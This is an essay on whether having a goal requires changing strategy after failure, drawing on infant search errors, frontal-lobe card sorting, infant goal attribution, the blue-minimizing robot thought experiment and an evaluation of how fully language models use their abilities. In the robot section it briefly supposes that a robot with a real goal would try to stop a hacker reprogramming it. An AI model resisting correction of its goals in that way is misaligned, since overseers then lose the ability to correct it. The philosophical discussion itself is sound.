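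The error is more common after more rounds at A. It also requires a wait of about three seconds for an eight-month-old and about five for a ten-month-old. An infant who makes the error usually keeps making it for five to seven trials, which researchers call an error run. The classic version disappears at around 12 months, although experimenters can produce similar errors at other ages and in cats, dogs, horses, donkeys and mules.

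Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who explain the error as a conflict between two tendencies. Each successful search at A strengthens a motor memory of going there, while only a short-term memory of the last hiding draws the infant to B. If the motor memory is stronger, the infant searches at A. This would explain why infants do better when they stand for the B trials instead of sitting, since the old movement no longer fits their posture. It would also explain why they don't reliably make the error in versions of the task that test only where they look.

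In 1978 the psychologist Gavin Bremner reported a variation in which infants found the toy by repeating their earlier movement, which usually makes them fail. Suppose that A is on the infant's left. After the A rounds, the experimenter moves her to the other side of the table, so that B is now on her left. She goes left again and finds the toy at B. An observer who saw only this trial would think that she had followed the toy to its new place. One trial is therefore poor evidence that an infant who succeeds is keeping track of the toy, or that one who fails doesn't want it.

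### Why the search still counts as goal-directed

Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant meets their conditions even during a run of errors. If someone moves the box while she is on her way to it, she changes direction. They found no study that put obstacles in an infant's path during this task, but infants facing steep slopes, cliffs or stairs can find other ways to get where they are going.

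Infants also react to finding nothing. Immediately after searching in the wrong place, they look at the people around them more often, and pupil measurements in related tasks suggest that they are surprised when an object isn't where they expected. After several trials, they start searching at location B. Some become frustrated and give up, though researchers usually exclude them from the results.

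The behaviour most relevant to the switching criterion is what an infant does in the seconds after she finds A empty. Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find almost no published record of this. Some experimenters told them that infants occasionally go straight from A to B, which would be a clear case of switching, but these accounts are informal and don't include a rate.

In an error run, the experimenter also ends each trial, hides the toy at B again and imposes another wait. The infant faces a new hiding each time, which isn't quite the same as repeating an act after it fails. Fabre similarly put his wasp back at an earlier stage of her routine whenever he moved the cricket. If experimenters left infants alone with both boxes after the first mistake, the run might be much shorter.

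Most of the evidence that the infant can switch therefore comes from outside the run, from later trials or other tasks. This supports the version of the criterion that requires only that a system be able to switch in some circumstances. Applied to single acts, the criterion gives the same strange result as it did for the wasp, since whether an infant wanted the toy on the third trial would depend on whether she would have tried B on the seventh. We have good reason to think she wanted it, because she searched for it, looked up when it wasn't there and had eagerly retrieved it in the earlier rounds.

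Barandiaran and Rama also suggest that a habit has its own goal of repeating itself, which conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. An overtrained rat's lever press might be such a habit. But if repetition can be a goal, then a compulsive lock-checker who checks the same door forever is achieving one, even though they use him as an example of behaviour without a goal. They could reply that a single habit is too simple to belong to an agent, since they compare it to a parasite. That reply may be right, but it makes having a goal depend on the agent's complexity rather than on whether it repeats itself blindly.

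### Sorting cards after brain surgery

Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, studied patients who had part of the brain surgically removed, often to treat severe epilepsy. According to Kolb's *Brenda Milner* (2022), she gave them the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test before and after surgery and found that removing part of the frontal lobes had a large and specific effect.

The patient sees four cards, which show a red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. She must match each of 128 other cards to one of these four. The correct rule may be to sort by colour, shape or number, but nobody tells her which, and she hears only "correct" or "incorrect" after each card. When she has been correct ten times in a row, the rule changes without warning. The test ends when she has completed six runs of ten or used all the cards.

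The results depended on which part of the brain the surgeons had removed:

| Area removed | Runs completed, before and after surgery | Total errors, before and after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Upper outer part of the frontal lobes | 3.3, then 1.4 | 54.9, then 73.2 |
| Lower frontal lobes (above the eyes) and temporal lobes | 5.3, then 4.9 | 24.7, then 27.6 |
| Back of the brain | 4.5, then 4.6 | 39.8, then 31.0 |

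We can compare the patients in the first row with someone who never changes her approach at all. Suppose the deck contains every combination of colour, shape and number twice, and a patient sorts by colour from the first card to the last. If the first rule is colour, she is correct ten times in a row. The rule then changes to shape, but on a quarter of the cards the colour and the shape match the same card on the table, so she will still hear "correct" a quarter of the time. On the remaining 118 cards, she will make about

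118 × ¾ = 88.5

errors, and she will almost certainly complete only one run. The patients averaged 1.4 runs and about 73 errors, so they did badly but rather better than someone who was completely stuck. The calculation also shows that a patient who perseverates gets some encouragement, as Hershberger's chicks did from their occasional successes.

Kolb's figures include all errors, not just perseverative ones, which are responses that would have been correct under the previous rule. Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019), in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, studied 328 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain and found more perseverative errors among those with damage to the right prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. But some people with frontal damage do well on the test, and damage elsewhere can also lower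 scores.

Milner's frontal patients had normal intelligence. In the groups she also tested for verbal fluency, the average IQ was 115 after surgery on the left frontal lobe and 108 after surgery on the right. If the lack-of-ability reply applies to them, they lacked the specific ability to drop a response that used to be right, rather than general intelligence.

The card-sorting test gives little direct evidence of what a patient wants, because she might be trying to sort correctly or just putting cards down because someone asked her to. But Nelson reports in *A Modified Card Sorting Test Sensitive to Frontal Lobe Defects* that many older hospital patients found the original test too difficult and distressing, which was one reason she devised an easier one. Patients who didn't care whether they sorted correctly would have had less reason to be distressed.

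### Three-year-olds who can say the rule

A patient doing a card-sorting task may repeat the old response because she hasn't worked out the new rule. Philip Zelazo and his colleagues ruled out this explanation for young children in 1996 by telling them the rule. In their task, each card shows a simple coloured picture, such as a truck or a star. Three-year-olds can sort the cards by colour with almost no mistakes. The experimenter then tells them to sort by shape instead, and may repeat the new rule before every card. Most of them keep sorting by colour.

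If the experimenter asks where the trucks go in the shape game, the same children point to the right place, but when the experimenter then hands them a truck, they put it in the wrong one. They make the same error when they start with shape and have to change to colour, so a preference for colour can't explain it. Most children can switch by the age of four or five.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules* suggests that a three-year-old can form a rule for each game but doesn't reflect on the two rules together, whereas a four-year-old can form a further rule about when to use each. Another explanation is that the child's memory of the new rule is too weak to override the old one. Children who switch rules answer questions about them faster than children who perseverate, even in a version of the task without the conflict between colour and shape, which supports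 this second explanation. If it is right, a three-year-old who can state the new rule still knows it less well than a four-year-old does.

Both explanations fit the lack-of-ability reply if difficulty in acting on knowledge counts as a lack of ability. But both assume that the child wants to follow the new rule. She might know what the experimenter wants and prefer to continue the old game. Her correct answers don't rule this out, because a child can know the rules of a game she isn't trying to play. The age pattern makes it less likely, since it would be a strange coincidence if most children lost their attachment to the old game at about four. Adults also have some difficulty switching between the same two rules, and they presumably aren't attached to either.

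### What would a thermostat need to show?

In each case, we have some reason to believe the person has the goal, apart from whether they change strategy. The infant looks up when the toy is missing, the patients are distressed by their mistakes, and the children follow the first rule correctly as soon as they hear it. The reply that someone has a goal but lacks the ability to change strategy needs independent evidence of this kind. We have no such evidence for a thermostat that keeps calling for heat from a broken boiler.

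Suppose an engineer adds a red light to a thermostat that comes on when the heating has run for an hour without warming the room. The thermostat now registers its failure, which an ordinary one can't do, but few people would say that the light gives it a goal. Barandiaran and Rama's remark about machines that merely record a failure applies here. The infant's surprise means more because it leads to other behaviour, such as looking at an adult who might help. If the engineer also made the thermostat shut down after three hours without warming the room, this wouldn't count as abandonment on their account either, because the thermostat has no other goal to turn to.

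Like the wasps, infants, patients and three-year-olds change their approach in other situations, so their behavior refutes only the version of the switching criterion that applies to single acts. To refute the version that applies to a whole repertoire, we would need someone who has goals but can't change her approach to anything.

We can imagine a patient with damage so extensive that she repeats every failed response, in everything she does. She tugs at a stuck drawer in the same way until someone opens it for her, and then she is pleased, takes out her glasses and puts them on. If the drawer stays shut, she cries, and we can suppose that she cries just as much when she is alone. This would answer a defender of the requirement who said that crying is another means because it gets her help. It would be very hard to deny that she wanted her glasses. Real damage this extensive might well remove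 her goals too, but the imaginary case suggests that feelings about success and failure can be enough to convince us that someone has a goal, even if she never changes strategy. We can't credit the thermostat with a goal on this basis, because it has no feelings about whether the room gets warm.

### Babies watching boxes

Infants also attribute goals to other things, and psychologists have studied which features of a moving object lead them to do so. In a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and his colleagues, infants repeatedly watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a block to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. Gergely's team then removed the block and showed them two new films. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other, it went straight to the large circle.

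Infants tend to look longer at something they don't expect. The twelve-month-olds in this experiment looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, as if they thought the small circle's goal was to reach the large one and expected it to get there efficiently. Other infants first saw the same jumps with the block out of the way, where jumping served no purpose. They looked at the two test films for about the same time, so the movements alone had not suggested a goal. In 1999 Gergely Csibra and colleagues reported that nine-month-olds also expected the efficient path.

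In *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) review a series of studies on when infants attribute goals. Kamewari and colleagues showed 6.5-month-olds a person, a humanlike robot or a plain box going round an obstacle to reach something. The infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot but not to the box, even though it moved by itself. Csibra suspected this was because the box always took the same route. When he repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes went round the left side of the obstacle and sometimes round the right, infants of the same age did attribute a goal to it. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Csibra concludes that variability is the most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent.

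Infants may not always need to see an object vary its behavior before they attribute a goal to it. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, a 2005 paper by Luo and Baillargeon, reported that even five-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that moved by itself. Biro and Leslie found in 2007 that the need for variability changes with age. They showed infants aged 6 to 12 months a wooden rod approaching a toy. The older infants attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had an obvious effect on the toy. The youngest did so only if the rod also reached the toy in varied ways.

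### Why varied paths are evidence of a goal

Varied paths help distinguish pursuing a goal from following a fixed path. A box that always follows the same line to a toy might be pursuing the toy or simply moving along that line. If it reaches the toy by whichever route is open, it isn't simply moving along that line.

Biro and colleagues showed forty-two twelve-month-olds a yellow ball that rolled into a red one and knocked it into the air. The red ball flew over a column and landed next to a blue ball. The column was randomly short, medium or tall on each trial, and the red ball always just cleared it. When the experimenters removed the column, the infants looked longer when the red ball still flew in an arc than when it went straight across. The difference was statistically modest, *F*(1, 40) = 4.61, but it suggests that the infants had attributed a goal to the red ball even though they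 could see another ball launch it.

The infants had some reason to suspect that something was aiming the ball. Each of them saw at least six trials. If the ball's arc had suited one of the three columns at random each time, the chance of it matching the column present on all six would have been (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. But the ball couldn't change course to avoid a column once it was launched. The experimenters who drew the animation were the ones with the goal of getting it over the column. Infants can also be wrong about living things. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, found that infants saw goals in movements no body could make, as long as the movements were efficient.

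Varied behaviour can lead an observer to see a goal in something that has none, and even young infants see goals without it. Six-month-olds who watch a person's hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys expect it to reach for the same toy after the toys change places. We would expect this if infants treat varied behaviour as evidence of a goal, useful when there is little other evidence but unnecessary when a familiar hand or face provides another reason to see one. If they thought having a goal required varying the means, they should look for variation in every case.

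A defender could reply that infants may see a goal only where they assume the agent would adapt. When Gergely's team removed the block, infants expected the circle to change its path. On this view, a hand doesn't have to vary its approach because infants already know how flexible hands are. More recent work confirms that infants expect adaptation. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when an agent took a needless detour after a helper had cleared the direct path, and the evidence for this was very strong.

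The reply shows that infants connect goals with adaptation, but they might do so in either of two ways. They might think that adapting is part of having a goal, or they might expect an agent with a goal to adapt if it can. In the second way, we expect a thirsty man to walk to a tap if he is free to, but we don't think he would stop being thirsty if someone tied him to a chair. Even if infants did think that adapting is part of having a goal, that would tell us about their idea of a goal, which could be mistaken, as it was about the ball.

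These experiments also don't show the change of strategy after failure that the switching criterion requires. Csibra's box varied its route, but every route worked, so infants never saw it run into the obstacle and then try another way round. Andrew Meltzoff tested infants' response to failure more directly in 1995. He found that 18-month-olds who had only seen a person try and fail to do something would then do it themselves. They didn't do this after watching a mechanical device fail. Later work found that 15-month-olds would also copy what a non-human agent was trying to do, if it had a face, moved by itself and responded to others. Like adults thinking about a stranded traveller and a thermostat, the infants seem to have needed some other reason to believe in a goal before they could see a failed movement as an attempt.

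## The blue-minimizing robot and language-model agents

Adults see goals in machines too. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander uses an imaginary robot to argue that this can be a mistake. The robot has a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera round and checks how much blue is in the picture. If the amount passes a threshold, it stops, fires at the blue area and then continues. Anyone watching would say its goal is to get rid of blue things. They might guess it is a surgical robot for destroying cancer cells that a doctor has dyed blue, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

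Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would reduce blue, but every time the robot enters the room, it fires through the hologram instead. Next he imagines someone fitting a colour-inverting lens over the camera. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it fires at yellow things instead of blue ones.

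A digital camera typically records a colour as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 255. Bright yellow is (255, 255, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). The lens in effect turns each amount *v* into 255 − *v*, so a yellow object registers as pure blue and a blue object registers as having no blue. The robot still follows the same rule, which does not refer to objects' real colours.

Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximizer chooses its acts by how good their results would be, whereas this robot does what its program specifies. We could try to attribute a more complicated goal to the robot, such as minimizing whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, bending a curve until it passes through every data point. In his view, the goal of destroying blue things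 belonged to the people who ordered the robot and was lost when they turned it into code.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module and teaching it exactly how hologram projectors work, but the robot still fires at the hologram. This seems to count against the lack-of-ability reply, because the traveller waiting for a cancelled train would take the bus if someone told him about it, while the robot doesn't change what it does after learning about the projector.

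However, the module doesn't control the laser. It can learn about the robot only by watching what it does, and is horrified when the robot starts shooting yellow things. One commenter said that if this program replaced their motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, they would conclude that they had lost control of their body, not that they now cared only about blue. Alexander gives the knowledge to a module that can't affect the shooting, so his example doesn't show that the part controlling the laser would still fail if it understood projectors.

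### Does running a program rule out having a goal?

Another commenter, arguing from control theory, said that denying the robot a goal because it runs a program is like denying it a goal because it consists of atoms. On this view, the robot controls the number of blue objects, its set point is zero, and firing the laser brings the number closer to zero. Blue objects that could survive a laser would defeat the robot, but it would still be a control system. The designers may have had another goal, such as killing terrorists, but the robot would still have its own.

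The post's author replied that a goal should stay the same when circumstances change. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-minimizing robot would not take the lens off even if it had an arm. So if we predict its behaviour from the goal instead of the program, we get it wrong. This objection is stronger than Bennett's about the thermostat, which was mainly that mentioning a goal added nothing to the rule about the switch.

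But having a goal doesn't require resisting a change to it. A woman who lets a friend talk her out of a holiday did want to go, even if she didn't resist. Later in the same exchange, the author accepted that the robot has a goal in the commenter's sense. He restated his claim, saying that the robot's goals depend on context and that it can't reflect on them. Someone who gives the lack-of-ability reply could agree with all of this.

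A third commenter suggested a different robot that would behave in the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. The commenter asked what such a robot could be said to want, given that the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells. The example also bears on the switching criterion. In the room with the projector, this robot would keep firing at the hologram because it can't revise its false belief that the next shot will work. It never changes its approach, yet it chooses each shot for the sake of an expected result, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by acting for a goal.

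### Does the robot register its failure?

The control theorist admitted that Alexander had designed his robot to be as close as possible to a mere stimulus-response link, and offered the thermostat as a clearer case of control. A thermostat removed from its room also just links a stimulus to a response, but in a heated room its switch affects the temperature its sensor reads next. The robot's shots also affect what its camera sees next, at least when there are real blue objects to destroy.

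A thermostat with a dead boiler keeps calling for heat because it still detects that the room is colder than its setting. Alexander's robot, by contrast, fires and moves on, whatever the shot has done. The hologram may be just as blue on the next sweep, but the robot detects only a blue object, not a failed shot, and responds exactly as it would to a new one.

An engineer could easily remove this difference by reprogramming the robot to keep firing until the blue patch disappeared. It would then stand in front of the hologram and fire forever, much as the thermostat keeps signaling for heat forever. The robot would have an error signal that lasted as long as the error did, but it's hard to believe that this small change would give it a goal if it had none before.

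An error signal also doesn't show whether the current means has failed. To detect that, a thermostat would have to record whether the gap between the actual and target temperatures was shrinking. The lens causes a further problem because it distorts the robot's reading, much as a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor distorts its reading.

A system might fail to switch strategies either because it has no other strategy or because it can't tell that its current one has failed. The blue-minimizing robot has both problems. If someone gave it a second weapon to use against projectors whenever the laser failed, it would never fire that weapon, because it can't tell that the laser has failed.

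### A mouse on ice

Another commenter suggested identifying a system's goals by asking which of its effects best explain its choices. If an agent chooses an action because it leads to a certain result, the choice should depend on whether the action really leads to that result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a similar idea into a formal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

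They contrast a firm that sets its price to make the most profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* and slips the other way with probability 1 − *p*. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

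*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

because it can either go right and find the cheese there or slip left and find it there. Kenton and colleagues start with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, which makes the chance 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. The table shows what happens if the experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of going the way it chose (*p*) | Chance the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
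|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse trying to get the cheese should choose right in the top and bottom rows and left in the others. In the third row, the cheese is usually on the right, but the ice is so slippery that the mouse has to set off left to get there. Hershberger's chicks faced a similar problem in an alley where they had to walk away from their food to reach it.

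After each change, the experimenter has to keep the new settings for many trials so that the mouse can learn about them, and record what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled down.

Further changes can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Or suppose the mouse's choices no longer affect where it goes. If they still followed the cheese's usual place, that would suggest the mouse was reacting to the cheese without choosing in order to get it. Devaluation tests serve a similar purpose with rats.

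Kenton and colleagues suggest using this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. They also hold that only a system that would adapt can be said to be trying to influence something systematically. This claim is close to the first premise of the thermostat argument, but it doesn't mention failure. A mouse that learned about the ice in advance might choose left without ever slipping. It also wouldn't have to invent anything, because going left was always one of its options.

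Their proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes, among other things, that every agent always makes the best choice available to it. This excludes the cases the lack-of-ability reply is about. A mouse that badly wanted the cheese but was too slow to learn about the ice would not count as an agent, and neither would the robot that always predicts its next shot will work. In Hershberger's alley, Chick No. 3 would probably pass and the five worst chicks would fail, although all of them wanted to eat. The definition seems to pick out agents that are good enough at learning, and it leaves open whether something could have a goal and be bad at pursuing it.

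### Counting the designers

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Because it doesn't adapt, they conclude that the thermostat on its own is not an agent.

A heater that cools the room is a fairer test than a dead boiler. When the boiler is dead, nothing the thermostat can do will help, so its failure to do anything else proves little. When the heater cools, the thermostat could do better with the switch it already has, by leaving the heater off in a cold room and turning it on in a hot one, but it can't change the rule that controls the switch.

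The homeostat can adapt when the consequences of its actions change, as it did when Ashby reversed a connection between two of its magnets. If this ability makes something an agent, the homeostat has a much better claim to being one than the thermostat.

But Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and they count this combination as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by earning rewards, in the same way. If the environment had been different during training, the program would have learned a different policy, so the training process is an agent. A policy that is frozen after training generally doesn't adapt any further, so it generally isn't an agent on its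 own.

The same division applies to the blue-minimizing robot. If its makers had known that someone would fit the lens, they could have written a different rule. Alexander would probably agree with Kenton and colleagues that the makers can adapt here and the robot can't. But Alexander says the makers' goal was lost when they turned it into code, whereas Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

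Counting the process that created a system as part of the system makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to say that the system has a goal. If a plumber chose a rock because it was the right size for a pipe, the rock and the plumber together would have adapted to a wider pipe, but nobody would conclude anything about the rock from this. It's not clear why the thermostat should get more credit for its designers' flexibility. Similarly, if food had always retreated from birds that walked towards it, natural selection would presumably have produced chicks that approached food differently. If we count natural selection as part of the system, every chick in Hershberger's alley passes the test, including those that chased the cup for a hundred trials.

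The second premise of the thermostat argument, that a thermostat never tries other means, is therefore true if "thermostat" means only the box on the wall, but false if it also includes the designers. People who use the argument clearly mean the box alone. That seems natural when the question is whether the thermostat has a goal, but someone investigating how a company's products influence people might reasonably include the designers.

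Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this division. Developers may fix a model's internal settings after training, but its next action can still depend on reports of what its earlier actions did. In one published run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to arrange some imaginary blocks in two towers. It announced that it had finished while still holding a block. The program running the task replied that not all the blocks were in towers. Without any change to its settings, the model then put the block down, which completed the task.

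### Measuring how hard a language model tries

That run comes from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), which defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier work on AI often measured it by how well a system performed, which can't distinguish a capable system that makes little effort from a weak one that does its best. The lack-of-ability reply depends on the same distinction between ability and effort.

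They compare a model's actual results with the results it could have achieved:

*GD* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two of four blocks make a tower of 17 cm on average. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A second model measures so badly that it could average only 16 cm, and it achieves that average.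 It scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues estimate *R*\* by testing each ability separately. For example, they ask the model only to find the height of one block and record how far off its answer is. Then they simulate what the model would build if it measured every block that well.

They used four main tasks:

- *Information Gathering* is the two-block tower. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings would cut this to 5%.
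- *Cognitive Effort* gives the heights and asks how to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and Execute* also requires the model to build those towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia will appear with the result.
- The *Combined Task* requires all of this without giving the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

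The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. All eight are now old, so the results are more useful as evidence about the method than about current systems.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the arrangement.

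The models fell short most clearly in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take multiple measurements, then went ahead without them and built a poor arrangement as a result. The same model was more careful in an Information Gathering run, where it measured four blocks once each, remeasured the two tallest until it had four readings of each, and built the best possible tower.

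Longer conversations don't fully explain why the models performed worse. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organize the same work themselves. Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done.

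A low score doesn't necessarily show a weak goal. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times, just as an animal's need to save energy conflicts with looking for food. The method also relies on the model trying harder at the separate ability tests than at the full task. A model that was equally careless at both would seem to have little ability and could score 1. Any attempt to separate ability from effort has this difficulty, because ability tests also require effort.

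### Rebuilding a fallen tower

None of the four main tasks isolates what a model does after its current approach fails, but Everitt and colleagues added a test that comes closer. The model has to stack 15 blocks, and the tower falls when it reaches a certain height. The program then displays a message that attributes the fall to wind and gives the model the choice to stop or start over. In one run, the tower fell at 11 blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied that it was determined to complete the task, then rebuilt the tower and placed all 15.

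Everitt and colleagues treat trying again after a setback as a natural sign of goal-directedness. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in much the same order by how readily they rebuilt as by their scores on the main tasks.

This is almost the opposite of the switching criterion. A model that rebuilds uses the same means again, like the sparrows that kept nesting in Russell's gutter. It isn't blind repetition, because the model has been told about the fall and explicitly offered the chance to stop. Repeating the act is also sensible if the wind caused the fall. If having a goal required switching, willingness to rebuild would not count in the model's favour, yet it seems to be at least some evidence that the model is working towards the full tower.

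But repetition can make a model seem more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many times a model measured a single block before giving its answer, on the assumption that a more goal-directed model would continue for longer. They found that some models, especially the weaker ones, got stuck repeating the same output. A looping model would have seemed extremely persistent, so they used the median number of measurements to keep a few such runs from distorting the result. They acknowledge that the count doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

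They also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones. Excluding these runs makes sense for measuring performance on completed tasks, but it may have removed some of the runs most relevant here, in which a model kept doing something that didn't work.

### How much depends on the observer?

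Alexander says that if people want to interpret his robot's behaviour as goal-directed, "that's their problem". One commenter made a similar point by joking that blue aliens who lived on laser energy would see the robot as an automatic baby feeder and wonder why anyone was confused about its purpose. Another asked how we could tell that the robot minimizes blue things, and not objects in general in a place where most objects are blue. The robot's simple rule is also less specific to blue than it seems. A white wall registers as (255, 255, 255) in RGB, so a robot that checked only the amount of blue would fire at that too.

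Kenton and colleagues point out that what counts as a decision or a goal under the formal definition also depends on which variables the observer chooses to include in the model. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the method will identify position as what the mouse cares about for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which even the number of agents depends on what we include in the description. In one kind of reinforcement learning, one part of the program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, chooses the action that the critic rates highest. If we include the critic's predictions, there are two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to follow the critic's advice. If we include only the action, its effect and the reward, there is one agent trying to get the reward. They consider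 both descriptions accurate.

This doesn't make goals a matter of opinion, because once we have chosen the variables and how to change them, an experiment can show whether the mouse's choices change. An observer who leaves out the cheese gives a less detailed description, and another observer can move the cheese to show what that description misses.

The observer's choices matter more for the measure of effort, because *R*\* depends on what we count as an ability. Take one of Hershberger's chicks that reaches the food on 5% of its trials by chasing the cup. Suppose that wandering at random would have succeeded on 20%. By sidestepping, Chick No. 3 succeeded on 90% of its last 60 trials. If we assume that every chick is able to do this, the chick that chases has a score of

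(0.05 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = −0.21

which Everitt and colleagues would call "anti-goal-directedness". If we assume instead that a chick can't help chasing food it sees at close range, then 5% is the best it can do. *R*\* is then 0.05 as well, and the score is 1.

An experimenter could narrow this down by testing the chick's abilities separately, starting with whether it can sidestep along the alley when there is no food in it. But a chick might do that easily and still be unable to do it with food in front of it, so the experimenter would have to decide which ability is relevant.

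The formula gives no score for a thermostat with a dead boiler. The room gets equally cold whether the thermostat calls for heat all night or opens and closes its switch at random, so *R*, *R*₀ and *R*\* are equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.
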